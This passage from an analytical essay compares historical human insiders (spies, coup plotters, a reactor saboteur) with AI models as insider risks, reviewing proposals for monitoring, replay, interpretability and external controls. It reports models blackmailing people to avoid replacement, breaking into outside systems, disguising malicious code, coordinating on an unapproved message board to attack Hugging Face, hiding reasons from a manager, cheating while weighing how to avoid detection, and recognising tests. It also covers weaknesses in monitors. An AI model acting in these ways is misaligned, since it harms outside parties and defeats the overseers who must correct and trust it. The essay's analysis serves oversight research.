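| The guards in Niger and Gabon | Stopping a coup (Niger); service to father and son (Gabon) | Probably 2023 in Niger; unclear in Gabon | A planned dismissal; a disputed election | Rumours in Niger | Nothing; other forces went along |
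| Spain's plotters | Armada's decades near the king | Tejero by 1978; Armada unclear | The vote on a new prime minister | Tejero's conviction, intelligence reports | The king's orders and other commanders' refusal |
| Doel 4 | A job and a badge | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps damaged pumps and glued locks | An automatic shutdown limited the harm |

### Patterns that loyal people also fit

In nearly every case, someone noticed a warning sign. A colleague reported Ames's spending, Hanssen's brother-in-law reported the cash in the drawer, and a court had already convicted Tejero. But these cases are weak evidence that institutions ignore warnings, because all eight were chosen for the table because a betrayal happened, and people remember the warnings that came true. The FBI also had apparent warnings about an innocent CIA officer, and it pursued him while Hanssen went on working. A sign is useful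 only if it is more common among traitors than among loyal people, which we can't learn from cases of betrayal alone.

Such a list can still show which responses help catch a traitor. The suspicion about Ana Montes rested on weaker evidence than the one about Hanssen, but only the suspicion about Montes was on file when investigators needed it. Both were spies, so selecting only guilty people can't explain the difference in outcome, though two cases are very few.

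Threats of removal also recur in these cases, and they seem dangerous mainly when the person threatened can hit back before the removal takes effect. Turanshah and Bazoum both lost power to armed men they were planning to replace, and Bazoum lived inside Tchiani's compound. But rulers often dismiss powerful subordinates and keep power. Al-Salih arrested the officers who had made him sultan and ruled for another nine years. In 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, and MacArthur flew home to parades. He had been in Tokyo, with an army that almost certainly would not have followed him against the president.

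Several institutions extended trust because they were in trouble. Allende needed a new army commander during a crisis, and German intelligence relied on Garbo because it expected an invasion and had few other sources in Britain. Pressure probably makes people check less. But the English royalists turned to William Marshal during a civil war, and he stayed loyal. Without a count of the emergency appointments that worked out well, nobody can say how much riskier such appointments are than ordinary ones.

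The cases differ most in when the disloyalty formed. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, repeat their finding that most known insiders turned after joining. This may overstate the share among all insiders, because infiltrators who prepare carefully may be harder to catch. If half of all insiders were infiltrators, and investigators caught 20 per cent of them but 60 per cent of those who turned later, three quarters of known insiders would have turned after joining, compared with half of all insiders.

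Records of spies and coups are also incomplete in different ways. Spies mostly enter the record when someone catches them. A coup attempt is hard to miss, but a general who considers one and decides against it leaves no record. Pujol is the only insider in the table whose victims never learned they had been betrayed, and historians know about him because his own side won the war and told the story.

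Accomplices make a secret harder to keep. Hanssen told nobody at the FBI and went undetected for more than twenty years. Tejero's 1978 plan failed because he described it to other officers.

### How rare betrayal is

Herbig's data include 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015. Roughly four million Americans held security clearances in 2015. If the number was similar throughout the period, there was less than one new known spy per million clearance holders each year. If investigators catch only one spy in ten, the true rate is about six per million each year.

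Coups are far more common than spying. Powell and Thyne counted 491 attempts between 1950 and October 2024. With about 150 independent countries in an average year, that is one attempt per country every 23 years. If each country had 20 officers in a position to lead a coup (an invented number), about one officer in 450 would try each year. That is hundreds of times the rate for spying, even if most spies escape detection. The two groups are not closely comparable, and coups cluster in a minority of countries. But a gap this large suggests that betrayal depends heavily on position and opportunity, so there is no single human rate to apply to AI.

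AI developers have better records for counting incidents, but they face the same difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found four incidents in which models got into real outside systems. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three but missed a batch containing the fourth, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million.

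A rate of misconduct means little without knowing how many agents had the chance to misbehave, whether they are generals or AI systems. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but the first stage of the scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only about 2 per cent of the transcripts. In AISI's hacking tests, where models had internet access and a hard task to finish, Mythos 5 broke its limits in nine of 43 runs.

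### Martin and Mercer's taxonomy

Martin and Mercer think the same variables can describe human and AI insiders. The March 2025 version of their paper lists six main ones: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence. The journal version omits competence from the list. Both versions add vulnerability, physicality and accountability.

| Variable | Question | Human example | AI example |
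|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Did the insider know the act was illicit? | Ames sold files on purpose but left a briefcase on the subway by accident | Mythos 5 planned how to disguise malicious code |
| External influence | Did an outsider direct it? | Cuban intelligence directed Montes | A misleading document can redirect a model |
| Covertness | How well did the insider hide it? | Hanssen hid his name even from the KGB | Mythos 5 used fake accounts but planned in readable text |
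| Timing | Did disloyalty come before or after access? | Before for Pujol, after for Ames | Faulty training before release, altered instructions after it |
| Access | What could the insider reach? | Hanssen's budget work covered his whole division | Agents on GenAI.mil can work with sensitive data |
| Competence | How much harm could the insider's skill do? | Pujol could run 27 imaginary agents | GPT-5.5 mostly found the attack too difficult |
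| Vulnerability | How could others exploit the insider? | Ames had debts | Some models respond to flattery |
| Physicality | Could the insider act on objects? | Someone at Doel drained the oil | Mostly through people or control systems |
| Accountability | Who answers for the harm? | A court jailed Tejero | The developer or user, if anyone |

This works well as a checklist. Some of Martin and Mercer's claims about AI have held up less well, partly because they described the models of early 2025. They thought then that an AI system was unlikely to become hostile solely because someone was about to decommission it. Three months later, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 86 per cent of runs in which replacement was the only threat. The journal version drops the prediction and discusses an earlier blackmail test, which it calls contrived. The prediction may still hold for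 ordinary use, and Anthropic has since trained blackmail out of its models, at least in tests.

They also wrote that AI systems generally interact with one another only in teams that people set up. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a series of hacking experiments. An investigation published on Redwood Research's site found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an essay Winter wrote with the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, calls this a "conspiracy". That word can fit whether or not the agents wanted company, as it can for Spain's plotters.

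Martin and Mercer's RUSI essay *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* predicted in January 2025 that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. By October, they said only that AI insiders "might" be harder to find. The evidence so far is mixed. AISI could reconstruct Mythos 5's attack in detail because the model had written out its reasoning. But investigators know only about incidents that left something to find, and the record of human spies has the same bias.

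Martin and Mercer's account of intention is the least convincing part of their argument. They discuss an experiment in which a model traded on an inside tip, knowing that management disapproved, and then hid the reason from its manager. They think this need not involve deceit, because the disapproval had no bearing on how the model pursued its goal of making money. That might explain the trade, but it is hard to see why the model hid the reason if the disapproval had no effect on it. The model could have been imitating stories about crooked traders, but its manager would still have been misinformed.

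In AISI's replays, Järviniemi and colleagues found that models had written about the possible harm in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Martin and Mercer call an insider intentional if it acts deliberately, knowing the act is illicit and potentially harmful. Some of these runs come close to that definition, whether or not the models have any awareness.

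An AI system's lack of a body may protect people less than it seems to, because the system can still cause physical effects if it can get people to act for it. Winter reports that Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

### Are the two risks "functionally indistinguishable"?

Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models belong in insider-risk programmes because they now have an insider's access and tests show that they can use it to do damage. This much is persuasive, and it matters because many American rules define an insider as a person and so don't clearly cover models.

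Two risks can fit one definition and still need different safeguards, as fire and burglary do under a home insurance policy. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may currently pose a higher risk than people, since existing programmes don't cover them. They also recommend testing each model adversarially in conditions like those of its intended job, which no agency could do to a recruit hundreds of times. Their phrase describes consequences accurately, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, but it is a poor guide to causes, warning signs and remedies.

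### Philby and counterintelligence for AI

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, wants intelligence agencies to have counterintelligence officers for AI. These officers would track which data each AI agent had used and which reports it had helped to write, and check whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. The agency would re-examine each model periodically, as it reinvestigates staff. If a model proved unreliable, the company that made it could patch it, but the officers would work out which past judgements to reopen, because only the agency can withdraw an intelligence estimate.

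Her main example is Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while a senior officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. He ran its anti-Soviet section and was later its liaison with American intelligence in Washington. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet official in Istanbul, offered to name Soviet agents in British government service. Philby warned Moscow and arranged to handle the case himself. By the time he reached Istanbul, Volkov had gone. Philby did this damage by controlling how MI6 responded to the offer, and he was also the person MI6 would have asked whether it was genuine.

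Graves argues that a model which selects and summarises reports would hold a similar position, because analysts would start from what it selected. Such use isn't far off. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI tools would help the agency's analysts draft key judgements.

The comparison fits the model's position better than its motives. Philby's distortions served Moscow, so investigators could ask who had gained from each failure. A model might consistently underrate one kind of report without anyone gaining. Graves's other example, Israel's failure to foresee the attack of October 1973, seems closer to this, since a search for a traitor would have found nothing. Israeli intelligence had plenty of evidence of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but discounted it because it assumed that Egypt would not attack before gaining air superiority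 and that Syria would not attack alone.

An officer trained to look for another Philby might therefore miss the more likely problem. But a record of which model influenced which judgement would be useful in either case and is probably the best part of the proposal.

### Nadella's case for trusting models less

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat models as insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He wants the controls to sit outside the model, so that they don't depend on judging its loyalty. Each organisation would decide for itself what a model can reach. Every important action would leave a record that the model cannot alter, no model would verify its own work, and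 an authorised person could stop it in the middle of a task. This extends a computer security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

The human cases give this a good deal of support. Bazoum's guard controlled the house he lived in, and Richard had taken over the institutions that might have judged his claim. At Doel, a two-person rule could have worked even if no one knew which employee was disloyal. Nadella's approach also covers honest mistakes, which a search for traitors would miss.

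Outside controls still need people to use them. The FBI's computers recorded Hanssen's searches, but nobody checked the records. An AI agent's monitor is often another advanced AI agent, which UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical practice. Nadella warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another. He proposes using different models and keeping their permissions outside all of them, but someone still has to judge whether a permitted action was a good one. A model that drafts intelligence estimates could mislead its readers without exceeding any permission.

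Tight controls also remove some of the benefits of delegation, so a company under pressure will be tempted to loosen them. Microsoft sells software for managing access and security, so Nadella has a financial interest in his argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### Replaying, copying and retraining

Investigators interviewed Ames and Hanssen after their arrests, when both men had reasons to distort their answers. AISI, by contrast, could return Mythos 5 to the moment before its attack and question it there. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as the task went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the developer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. A person who talks himself into something over several months seldom leaves such a clear record.

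Replay gives supervisors an advantage, but perhaps a temporary one. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. If later models also recognise simulations this often, replays will become less informative as models become more capable. Outside investigators also need the developer's help. OpenAI gave the people investigating the Hugging Face attack over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but a less cooperative company might not have.

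Researchers can learn about all copies of an AI system by testing one, but a fault that would affect only one employee in a human workforce can affect every copy.

Retraining, when it works, may be the supervisors' greatest advantage, since Turanshah could not change his father's men that way. But a model that cared about its present goals would have a reason to resist retraining, much as the mamluks resisted dismissal.

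Models can also change without anyone intending it. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep adjusting a deployed system's instructions until it behaves differently. They warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original system. An organisation that checked a model once and then accepted every update would be like an employer who vetted one person and then let other people use his badge.

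### Looking inside a model

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a model as it works, whereas a polygraph could not show Ames's examiners what he was thinking. Graves describes an Anthropic method, Natural Language Autoencoders, that translates some of these numbers into ordinary language. The translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview believed they were in a test more often than their written answers indicated. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translation indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection.

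Graves concludes that an agency that could have inspected a model but chose not to would struggle to defend that choice afterwards. That seems right, although the translation is only partial and could be wrong. The translations would also become less useful if developers trained models until they looked innocent, just as denouncing coups becomes less meaningful once generals know that presidents reward it.

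Inspection clearly gives supervisors an advantage, but some of it is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving and found that many are weakening, some faster than expected. One worry is that models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. Nadella says companies should refuse to accept this, though he grants that even readable reasoning is not fully dependable.

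### No family, pension or prison

An AI system has no divorce to pay for and no children to be kidnapped, as the families of the Northern Bank's managers were. This removes some of the most common reasons people betray their employers or countries, but it also removes much of what keeps people loyal. Hanssen, who had a pension to lose, said a greater risk of detection would have deterred him. In the timing model used for Garbo, an agent with nothing to lose attacks at lower odds of success. Whether an AI system has anything to lose depends on its goals, if it has lasting goals at all.

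Punishment is also hard to apply to a model. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains that the law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so they have no legal duties to follow. He wants developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally for their principals, and he proposes giving the agents legal duties so that there is law for them to follow. These duties would set a standard for the agents' design, but they would not deter a model as the threat of prison deters a person.

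Legal pressure therefore has to fall on the companies and people responsible for the model, and for now it is weak. Tech Policy Press's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* cites a legal analysis that found new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. A developer can also escape blame more easily if nobody can reconstruct what its agents did, so courts as well as engineers have a reason to want readable records.

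Because AI systems lack personal ties, they are probably less likely to betray their principals for private gain and harder to deter when they have another reason to do so. The 2026 attacks suggest that trying to finish a task can be such a reason.

### Short records and superior ability

Ames had worked at the CIA for more than twenty years before he spied, but a new version of an AI model has no record of its own, and its predecessor's record can mislead in either direction. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, each newer Claude Opus model attacked less often than the one before, while each newer OpenAI model attacked more often. Anyone who had judged GPT-6 Astra by GPT-5.5's clean result would have been badly wrong. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as AISI could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems, but the body would have to say how much of the record passes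 from one version to the next.

A new version can build up a large record quickly, though. Suppose a model completes a million ordinary tasks in a few weeks without serious misconduct. If its true rate of serious misconduct were three in a million, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, so the rate is probably lower. No human employee could offer comparable evidence, but it covers only ordinary tasks. If an opportunity worth betraying someone for comes up once in ten million tasks, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first million contained none. Similarly, Garbo's superiors in Madrid had hundreds of his letters, but these were little evidence of what he would do when an occasion as important as D-Day came.

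The difference that most clearly works against supervisors is that AI systems may become more capable than the people overseeing them. Investigators were about as clever as Ames and Hanssen, and they had time. An AI insider works faster, and Martin and Mercer point out that its training data may have included every known insider case. Supervisors can use AI to keep up, but they then have to decide how far to trust those systems, which will also have short track records.
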